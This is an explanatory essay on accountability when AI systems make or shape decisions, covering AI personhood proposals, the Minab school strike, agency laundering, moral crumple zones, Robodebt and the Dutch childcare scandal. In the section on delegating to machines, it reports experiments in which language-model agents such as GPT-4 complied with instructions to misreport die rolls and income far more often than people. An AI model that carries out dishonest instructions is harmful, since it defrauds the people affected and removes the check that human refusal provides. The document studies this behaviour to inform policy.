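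*Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) gives the main argument against making robots legal persons. It accepts that a legislature could do this, since legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that the law already gives to companies. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant think it would do more harm than good to the people the law exists to serve. A robot may have no money and nothing to lose, so someone who won a case against it could get nothing, and the company that made or used the robot could avoid liability.

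A legislature could require every electronic person to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money. That would help victims because the insurance would pay them, but governments can require companies to insure their software without making it a person.

Some researchers have since proposed more limited versions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart. For instance, the law could give an AI agent an identity that courts can sanction without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Courts do something comparable under maritime law when they seize a ship to satisfy a claim. Sanctioning the agent could be useful if nobody could identify its owner, provided it had assets a court could reach. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would give AI agents legal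 duties without legal rights. It mainly aims to have developers build agents that refuse to break the law, so people would remain responsible for the design.

Idaho and Utah had ruled out legal personhood for AI by 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, and Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, filed for the 2026 session, would do the same. The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and leave responsibility for harm with people and companies. Such bans prevent a company from using the argument that failed in the Air Canada case, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. But unless the law also specifies who is liable, a victim still has to work out whether to pursue the developer, the owner or the user.

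### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone had to check the school.

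US officials quoted in press reports blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

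These accounts could all be true. Software can process an old record as its designers intended, and an officer can then trust the result too much. If the officials are right, there may be no culpability gap, because failing to update a record or ignoring a warning is an ordinary human fault. If nobody ignored a warning and the officer had good reason to trust the system, the case would be closer to one Sparrow raised in 2007, when he asked whether we can still hold a pilot responsible for a decision that relied on wrong information from an AI system.

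The failure of public accountability is clearer. Nine months after the war began, the families had no official explanation. They are unlikely to get one by suing the US government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision leaves open who that person was, what the system showed about the building, and whether anyone had time to check that it was a school.

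## What changes between people and institutions when the machine is treated as the decider?

An official who says "the computer decided" can change what people do next, even if the official is wrong about what computers can do. If they believe the claim, claimants stop asking for the manager and managers stop checking the files. They only have to act as though something else has already settled the question, whether or not they think the software has a mind. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, shares Véliz's worry that treating machines as moral agents helps their makers avoid responsibility. Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control, such as the reviewer who clicked "confirm."

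### Agency laundering

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Roughly, someone launders her agency when she gives a machine, a procedure or another person real power over a matter she is responsible for, presents this substitute as neutral or reliable, and so obscures her responsibility for the result.

The head of the benefits agency would do this by telling the legislature that an objective system had found 30,000 claimants in breach of the rules, without mentioning that the agency's staff had decided what the form would ask. The head could delegate the same decisions openly by saying who chose the system, admitting that it makes about 12,000 mistakes a year, and defending the decision to use it. The software would be the same, but the legislature would then know whom to question.

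One example is the evaluation of schoolteachers. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised students' test scores, and relied on the estimates when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept the calculations secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their complaint about unfair procedure to trial, and the district settled. Each score was a judgment that the district had chosen to rely on, but the district treated it as a fact about the teacher. It could do so without anyone claiming that the software was a moral agent.

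Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap in that someone is responsible, but other people have trouble seeing it. A manager who says there is a responsibility gap may even be the one laundering agency.

The concept of laundering is harder to apply when relying on a process is reasonable. A doctor who starts treatment because of a blood test also trusts a procedure she could not carry out herself, and calls it reliable. But she can explain why she trusts the laboratory, order a second test if the result looks odd, and answer for the treatment. So before accusing an official of laundering, we need to decide what someone in that job should be able to explain.

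### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology and the organization behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had to work out in the dark what was wrong, and they stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming "pilot error" leaves out how automation had shaped what they knew and had practiced.

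A later case shows that the person in the crumple zone may also be partly at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. It also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent inattention, which is predictable when someone's job is to monitor a self-driving car.

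In agency laundering, an organization presents the machine as the decider. A moral crumple zone forms when people insist on holding a human responsible and settle on the nearest one. An organization can benefit from both. The benefits agency might credit an algorithm it calls objective while things go well, then blame the reviewer named on the file when newspapers report a suspension.

### Ethics sinks

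Governments already have a system for transferring responsibility, which *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes as a bargain. Officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they take little blame for decisions that follow the rules. That blame passes up a chain of people to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. Discipline works because everyone in the chain has something to lose, such as a promotion, a job or their liberty.

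Software has no career to protect, and even a program that responds to penalties today may stop doing so after an update. If officials treat it as one of the responsible parties, any blame that reaches it stops there. Schmitz and Bryson call this an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. In the benefits agency, managers might retrain the algorithm after a scandal and feel that they had punished the culprit, although no person had answered to the claimants.

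Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable. They blame choices about how to design the software and the institution around it, and set three conditions for using AI legitimately in a bureaucracy:

- Clear and just lines of accountability lead to people for every decision that involves AI.
- People can verify that the system is working correctly.
- The AI does not undermine the bureaucracy's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

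An agency cannot meet the condition on accountability just by putting a reviewer's name on each file. Schmitz and Bryson require the accountable person to have something to lose and the freedom to decide differently, and someone in a moral crumple zone lacks that freedom.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can verify a system without understanding its inner workings. If software marks the points on which two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it is right. This is easy when the answer is on the page, but checking a claimant's excuse may mean calling a hospital, which a hurried reviewer cannot do. Schmitz and Bryson say that such checks are always feasible in a bureaucracy. They may be right, but an agency that adopted the software to save money has a reason not to pay for the checks.

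The argument for the stability condition is that officials have different moral outlooks, so they correct one another, question strange instructions and sometimes report wrongdoing. Replacing many of them with one system removes some of that protection, even if the system is neutral. This complicates the case against inconsistent caseworkers, because the differences that make their decisions inconsistent also make it less likely that all of them will carry out a bad order.

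### How much agency do people see in machines?

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 975 American adults each rated 13 of 26 things, such as a rock, a cat, a corporation and ChatGPT, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

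An adult human scored 94. The highest-rated AI, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software, scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT was level with a cat, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which scored 23, was level with a crab. Every AI scored well below a corporation.

Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, ranked highest among the AIs for planning and self-control but relatively low on moral agency, so participants were not simply rating intelligence. They thought ChatGPT could feel about as much pleasure and pain as a rock. The car may have scored high mainly because it can kill people. One of the questions probably encouraged this, since a person who says it would be very wrong for a car to hurt someone may only mean that the injury would be very bad. The survey suggests that many people would assign some responsibility to a machine, but it does not show whether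 they see the machine as anything like a person.

### Getting a machine to do it

People who can put some responsibility on a machine may use it to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game used in hundreds of studies of cheating. Participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would get 60.

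In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. The groups that used a machine differed in how they gave it instructions.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told a machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Trained a machine by choosing honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
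| Set a dial on a machine between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people were free to do the reporting themselves, gave very similar figures for those who chose to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine. The 15% figure may overstate the effect, because a person who set the dial near the middle may have seen this as a compromise rather than a lie. But the pattern remained when the researchers relabeled the dial, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

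No manager at the benefits agency would write a rule to suspend people who have good excuses. Asking the software to minimize overpayments would be much easier and could have the same result.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. They asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants were slightly more willing to have a machine cheat. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent.

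Machine agents were much more likely than people to comply with requests for outright cheating. In the die game, 93% of the GPT-4 agents and 42% of the people complied, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. Many of the people refused even though it lost them money. A manager who gives improper orders to human staff therefore risks having some of them refuse, and using software instead may remove that risk.

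Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which worked best when placed at the end of the user's message. An agency that relied on such bans would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and forbid it specifically.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. The finding about the dial remains more relevant because it concerns what people ask for, which does not depend on how readily a particular model complies.

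People may even use an AI that adds nothing to the decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the others. Participants with more generous attitudes were more likely to use ChatGPT, which suggests that it helped them feel better about keeping the money, rather than attracting people who were already more selfish. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

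A larger study found that delegating to an AI had a similar appeal when the person choosing had no money at stake. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) gave participants a choice between two real donations, one providing a mosquito net for one child and the other vitamin A for seven. Some could delegate the choice to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. In a first experiment with 800 people, 17% of those offered an AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In a second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

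Hüholt and Szech argue that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so they can pass the burden to it. In their second experiment, people offered an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. The ratings did not change among people offered a human delegate. People who delegated to an AI also felt less responsible than people who delegated to a person.

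The participants' own explanations fit this less well. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to an AI said it would make a better decision. Only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. These answers could be the self-justification that Hüholt and Szech suspect, but some people may sincerely have expected the AI to choose better. The change in ratings is also small, so it probably explains only part of the AI's appeal.

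### Who gets the blame?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. In the experiment, 149 people solved logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. The people affected could raise or cut the decision-maker's own pay by up to €4.

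Participants in the algorithm group gave an average reward of €0.85 when a decision-maker's own answer had failed and €1.30 when the algorithm had failed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). In the group with human delegates, the corresponding rewards were €0.73 and €0.83, and the difference was not significant.

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can use machines to avoid punishment, though the "punishment" was mostly a smaller reward. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because they found a significant difference in one group but not in the other, which doesn't establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the groups.

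In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, 56% of people offered an algorithm delegated to it, while 46% of those offered a human delegate used one. The difference was not significant, which Feier and colleagues found reassuring. But Hüholt and Szech found gaps of about the same size with far more participants, so the experiment by Feier and colleagues may have been too small to detect a real preference for machines.

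Other studies give conflicting results. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), selfish people who had followed an AI's advice seemed more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but they received about the same punishment. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reports that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but usually blame the driver more when a partly automated car and its driver both fail to react. One study it cites found that people blame such drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, which is very close to what Elish describes. With discrimination, people are less outraged at a machine than at a person, perhaps because they suspect only the person of having meant it.

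Some of these conflicts arise because the researchers asked different questions. Feier's participants could reward or penalize only the person who had delegated, while participants in the driving studies could divide blame between a driver and a car. Blame may also depend on who carries out the act. An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI in a story about hacking. When the AI had moderate autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. If that holds more widely, an institution can reduce its share of the blame by having a program or a junior employee act last.

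A court could rule that software cannot be at fault, but people who blame the software would then have to assign that blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. Of those who passed a check on their understanding, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

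One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with losses of $100,000 would receive $75,000. If the company had taken on the AI's whole share, the victim would have received $90,000.

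In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the fault moved to the victim or the user. This figure assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's fault. If everyone's share should instead rise in proportion, the victim or the user took on too much in 27% of the judgments. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate together, so real juries may behave differently. But the results suggest that denying legal personhood to AI, as several American states have done or proposed, will not by itself shift blame to the companies behind it. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover the full amount they are owed from any party that carelessly deployed or used generative AI.

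### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shifted burdens of this kind onto hundreds of thousands of people. The government used it to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. Critics coined the name, which makes it sound as though a robot was to blame.

Centrelink, the benefits agency, calculated many payments from what a person had earned each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink. This averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have one.

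Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other six months and correctly reported no income for that period. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would seem entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

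Australian officials had compared tax and benefit records for many years before Robodebt. A mismatch gave an officer a reason to investigate. The officer could demand pay records from the employer, work out what the person had actually earned each fortnight, and then decide whether there was a debt. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year this way.

The automated version, which began in 2016, removed most of this work. The software found the mismatch, sent the letter, calculated the debt and could issue the demand without an officer looking at the file. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

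The letter asked people to go online and confirm or correct their income. Anyone who disagreed had to find payslips or bank statements that might be more than five years old, although Centrelink had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. If someone did not reply, the software used the average. Some people never received the letter because they had moved, and first heard about the debt from a collection agency.

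The law still required the government to establish that a person owed money before it could demand repayment. The citizen's claim to keep her benefits had not changed, and neither had the agency's power to get records from employers. But the agency had stopped using that power, so in practice she had to prove that she owed nothing, and her silence counted as evidence against her. There was also no longer an officer who might have noticed that a student's earnings all came from a summer job.

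### Who answered for Robodebt?

The people who objected first had little power to stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher body and went on raising debts in the same way. That year, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department that the system was claiming money from people who owed nothing. She is the kind of official Schmitz and Bryson want bureaucracies to keep.

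Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it was invalid. The government stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds and settled a class action. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

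In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it "neither fair nor legal." Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would need new legislation, but the proposal sent to the cabinet said no new law was necessary. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives while facing Robodebt claims.

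Few individuals have faced consequences, and taxpayers have paid the compensation. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could penalize only those who still worked for the government, and the penalties were reprimands, fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

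Robodebt did not require advanced AI. The debt calculation was little more than a division, and officials had used averaging by hand in a pilot before the automated system began. Robodebt therefore fits poorly with the view that accountability fails because algorithms are opaque. Schmitz and Bryson's condition on verification would have been easy to meet, since an official could have checked a result against the person's payslips in minutes, but the government did not require this check.

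Robodebt's legal fault lay largely in the policy rather than the software, since averaging incomes by hand was no more lawful. But officers probably could not have made so many false claims without the software. The government would have needed far more staff, many of whom would have seen the payslips. Automation also let the government describe the demands as the product of matching data, which sounded like checking facts. The annual incomes were accurate, but the government wrongly treated them as evidence of what people had earned in a particular fortnight. Using automation this way comes close to agency laundering, although the paper trail was good enough for the royal commission to trace the decisions back to people.

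### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a similar scandal with a more sophisticated algorithm and more human involvement. Its tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefits. Officials often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution.

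From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later found to be unlawful discrimination. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was not told why a score was high.

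The model helped select whom the authority investigated, but people and the law set the severe penalty. The country's highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticized the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the next election and stayed in office until 2024, when many of the parents were still waiting for compensation.

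## Is a person wronged when no human decides their case?

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal harmed people through wrong decisions. Suppose instead that the benefits agency's new algorithm reads medical letters, shows no bias and decides as a careful expert would. A man skips three compulsory appointments because he doesn't feel like going, ignores two letters asking for his reasons, and loses his payment overnight. The decision is correct, but no person has looked at his file.

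If an algorithm correctly stops a man's payment, he can't complain that the agency kept money it owed him. He has a complaint only if the agency owed him something besides the right result, such as attention, reasons or a chance to ask for leniency. The timing also matters. Under some arguments, a person must decide before the payment stops, while under others it is enough that he can appeal to a person afterward.

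### Whose duty is it?

A claim normally corresponds to somebody's duty. Eggert (2023) points out in *Autonomised harming* that if violating a right means breaching a duty, and machines have no duties, it is hard to say how a machine's victim has had a right violated. She calls this problem "Agency Without Duties" and considers three possible solutions, with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in mind.

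The first option is to treat the harm as bad luck, like a lightning strike. Eggert finds this inadequate because people have rights against being harmed, and violating those rights usually gives them a claim to compensation. The second, which she takes from the philosopher Judith Thomson, is to accept that something without duties can violate a right. Critics reply that a falling boulder could then violate rights too. The third is to program a machine to act as though it had duties. Eggert compares this to someone in a closed room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The machine might give correct answers, but it would not be acting out of respect for anyone.

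Ordinary duties mostly solve the puzzle in the benefits agency's case. An employer whose payroll software fails to pay an employee has breached its duty to pay her. Similarly, if an algorithm wrongly stops the income of the woman whose child is in the hospital, the agency has breached its duty to her, even if none of its staff were careless. The puzzle is harder when a self-driving car hits a stranger even though its maker and owner took every reasonable precaution. Neither owed him a guarantee of safety, so the car may have injured him without anyone breaching a duty.

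The agency no longer owes the payment to the man who skipped his appointments, but Eggert suggests another duty that it might have breached. She thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. Such agents notice what matters morally in a situation, can reason about it when values conflict, and care about getting the answer right. People who delegate a moral judgment to an algorithm would breach this duty by doing so, whatever the algorithm then decided.

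Eggert says that this is why we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges. But we would also expect a psychopath to be cruel and make mistakes, which makes the comparison less decisive. If he always reached the right verdict, it would be harder to tell how much of the objection remained. Eggert thinks people's interest in a human decision-maker could settle the matter for criminal sentencing but not for sorting recycling, and she leaves open where the line falls.

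### Someone to bear the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a fuller account of what might be missing when no human decides. She assumes that AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts, and focuses on high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve as human moral agents, whatever they have achieved.

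Susienka argues that showing this respect requires a person who understands how the decision will affect someone's life, endorses it for that particular individual and communicates it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A clerk who reads out a life sentence chosen by a program has not borne it, even if a good judge would have chosen the same sentence.

She thinks delegation also harms the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to impose a punishment keeps having to consider whether the law is just. Citizens who leave hard decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them and stop feeling responsible for what their society does. This would be a reason to keep human judges even if no defendant had a complaint.

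Respect cannot require a human decision every time the state does something important to someone. Many public pensions start at an age fixed by law, and nobody thinks this insults pensioners, even though no official considers each case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, similarly notes that a legislature can transform people's legal position without hearing from any of them. Susienka's argument is strongest when someone has to judge a person's conduct or needs within an existing relationship. The suspended man's case is somewhere in between, because the agency has judged his conduct and taken away his income, but he may never have met a caseworker.

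A more practical objection is that officials often don't bear the moral weight of a decision either. A reviewer who has 58 seconds per case reads a name and clicks a button. Huq adds that a hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines your failings and may take a dislike to you. An official who suspends the man's payment out of contempt arguably wrongs him, even though the suspension is correct. An algorithm feels no contempt, so replacing the official with one would remove one wrong.

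Susienka could reply that an absence of contempt is not the same as recognition. That is true, but then her argument supports giving caseworkers more time and gives little reason to keep a hurried reviewer. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best available option, and she would let people choose an AI judge, for instance if the courts have a history of bias against people like them.

An appeal would not fully meet Susienka's demand, because it helps only those who ask for it and comes after the machine has already imposed the loss. Having a caseworker approve each suspension in advance might be enough, since her main requirement is that a person endorse the decision. But she doubts that approving a machine's output protects anyone's dignity in practice, because reviewers face pressure to agree. To satisfy her, the caseworker would need time to understand the man's situation and real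 freedom to refuse.

### Reasons that someone can stand behind

Software can write an entirely true letter telling the man that the agency suspended his payment because he missed three appointments and gave no excuse.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases an individual right to explanation on people's interest in looking after themselves within institutions that have power over them. They need to know the rules so they can plan, and the grounds for a decision so they can contest it. A letter that accurately explains the rules and the grounds is enough for both purposes, whoever or whatever wrote it.

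But to stand behind a reason, a person has to do more than state it. They have to consider objections, apply the reason to similar cases, and withdraw the decision if the reason turns out to be bad. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter discusses the view that an authority can give us binding reasons to act only if it has the standing to hold us accountable. The man can reasonably expect some accountability from the agency in return. A language model can keep producing reasons for as long as he asks for them, but this does not commit anyone at the agency to defending them.

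A person can take responsibility for a decision they did not make. A new manager can defend or abandon a predecessor's policy, and an appeal court can adopt a lower court's reasoning as its own. So under this argument, an appeal to a human official would be enough, as long as the official knows the algorithm's actual grounds and doesn't make up plausible ones afterward.

Huq doubts that the state owes people reasons as often as this suggests. The US Supreme Court, for example, refuses to hear most of the cases people bring to it and doesn't explain why. He also argues that algorithms have reasons behind them, because their designers chose the goal, the data and the inputs. This argument holds for the rule that missed appointments count against a claimant, but it is weaker when a model has learned to combine hundreds of details in a way that nobody chose, and the man wants to know why that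 combination counted against him.

A related complaint is that algorithms judge people by statistics. Susienka says that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." Huq explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen may be no more reliable, but her belief depends on what the screen shows. If the screen was not blue, she should ask whether something is wrong with her eyesight, while the owner was merely unlucky.

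Suppose the algorithm had suspended the man because 95% of people with his work history have no valid excuse. It would have been right about him, but it would have done the same if he had been in the hospital. His missed appointments and unanswered letters, by contrast, are evidence about what he did. Huq accepts that the distinction between statistical and individual evidence can matter when the state assigns blame for past conduct, though he thinks it matters less for predictions. He also points out that software can use evidence about the individual, and that people often rely on generalizations. A caseworker who relied on the same statistic would treat the man just as badly as the algorithm, so this complaint is about the evidence used, not the lack of a human decision-maker.

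### Discretion and mercy

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what is easy to quantify, which changes the decision. The question of whether someone behaved reasonably can be replaced by how many appointments she attended. A language model can read a letter about a sick child, but it may still apply a bad rule when deciding the case.

An official uses discretion when a rule leaves the answer open or its drafters overlooked something. The woman with the child in the hospital needs discretion, because by any sensible reading of the law's purpose she should keep her payment. Mercy is leniency toward someone who has no such claim. The man who skipped his appointments might ask for mercy because he has started attending again, or because he will lose his home without the money.

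Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. But a person can be entitled to have a request for mercy considered without being entitled to receive it, just as a job applicant can demand a fair reading of her application but not the job. Australia's 2022 change to its rules on cancelling payments, for example, required officials to consider leniency but did not require them to grant it.

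People can also be wronged when a human decides their case. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and that some studies found larger racial disparities. A defendant is treated unfairly if he gets a longer sentence than someone with the same record because his judge felt less sympathy, and he is unlikely to find out.

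Huq's other objection is that a person's unusual circumstances are irrelevant when the law lists every fact that counts. He thinks that even under a broader standard, thousands of past decisions may settle which facts matter. His objection is convincing for a rule about age or income. But legislators often write phrases like "reasonable excuse" because they cannot list everything that might happen, and a new kind of emergency will not appear in past decisions.

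Huq would keep machines out of decisions that call for ethical judgment. This is a large concession, because whether an excuse is reasonable is partly an ethical question. His argument therefore doesn't cover many of the agency's hardest cases, and his position is much closer to that of the defenders of human decisions than his conclusion suggests.

An appeal to a human official can satisfy the argument from discretion and mercy, since mercy can come after the initial decision, as a pardon comes after a sentence. The official must have the power to depart from the rules, and any disputed payment should continue until she decides, because mercy does little for someone who has already lost his home.

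### Power that people can question

The remaining argument concerns everyone who lives under the agency's rules. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that government by algorithm can threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even when it produces good results, because it limits people's opportunities to take part in and understand those decisions. He is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and adapting to them.

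Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for computer systems through which governments and others exercise power over people, by controlling their access to information, the goods they receive and the choices open to them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that power must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to people with the right to use it. A wise and kind dictator meets only the first requirement. Lazar concludes that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them follow proper procedures and have the right to use their power.

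Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer lottery to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the winners. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Even if he won the lottery, neither of you can prove it, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the stranger any authority. In another example, a woman who bases every decision on her horoscope happens to do very well. She still governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good ones. Lazar says the same of a community that runs itself by methods it cannot understand.

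*Public Conception of Political Authority* similarly distinguishes an authority that acts "in our name" from one that acts "for us." An agency that gave everyone the right payment by a method closed to the public might be acting for its citizens, but they could hardly regard its rules as their own.

One objection is that people care more about accuracy than explanation. A patient would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can show whether the drug works, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Public agencies often cannot test their predictions as well, and their interests may conflict with those of the people they govern.

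A deeper objection is that a government might be legitimate even if ordinary people cannot tell that it is. Few voters could check the statistics behind an election audit, but the result may still be valid. Lazar does not expect citizens to understand every technical detail, so he could allow them to rely on independent experts. It is unclear how much checking citizens can leave to experts before they are simply trusting another authority.

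Lazar thinks that a person who receives a justified decision often has no valid complaint about it, although the agency may have infringed his right to a proper procedure. In Lazar's view, the wrong is mainly to the political community. The suspended man is wronged as a citizen, as are neighbors who have never claimed benefits.

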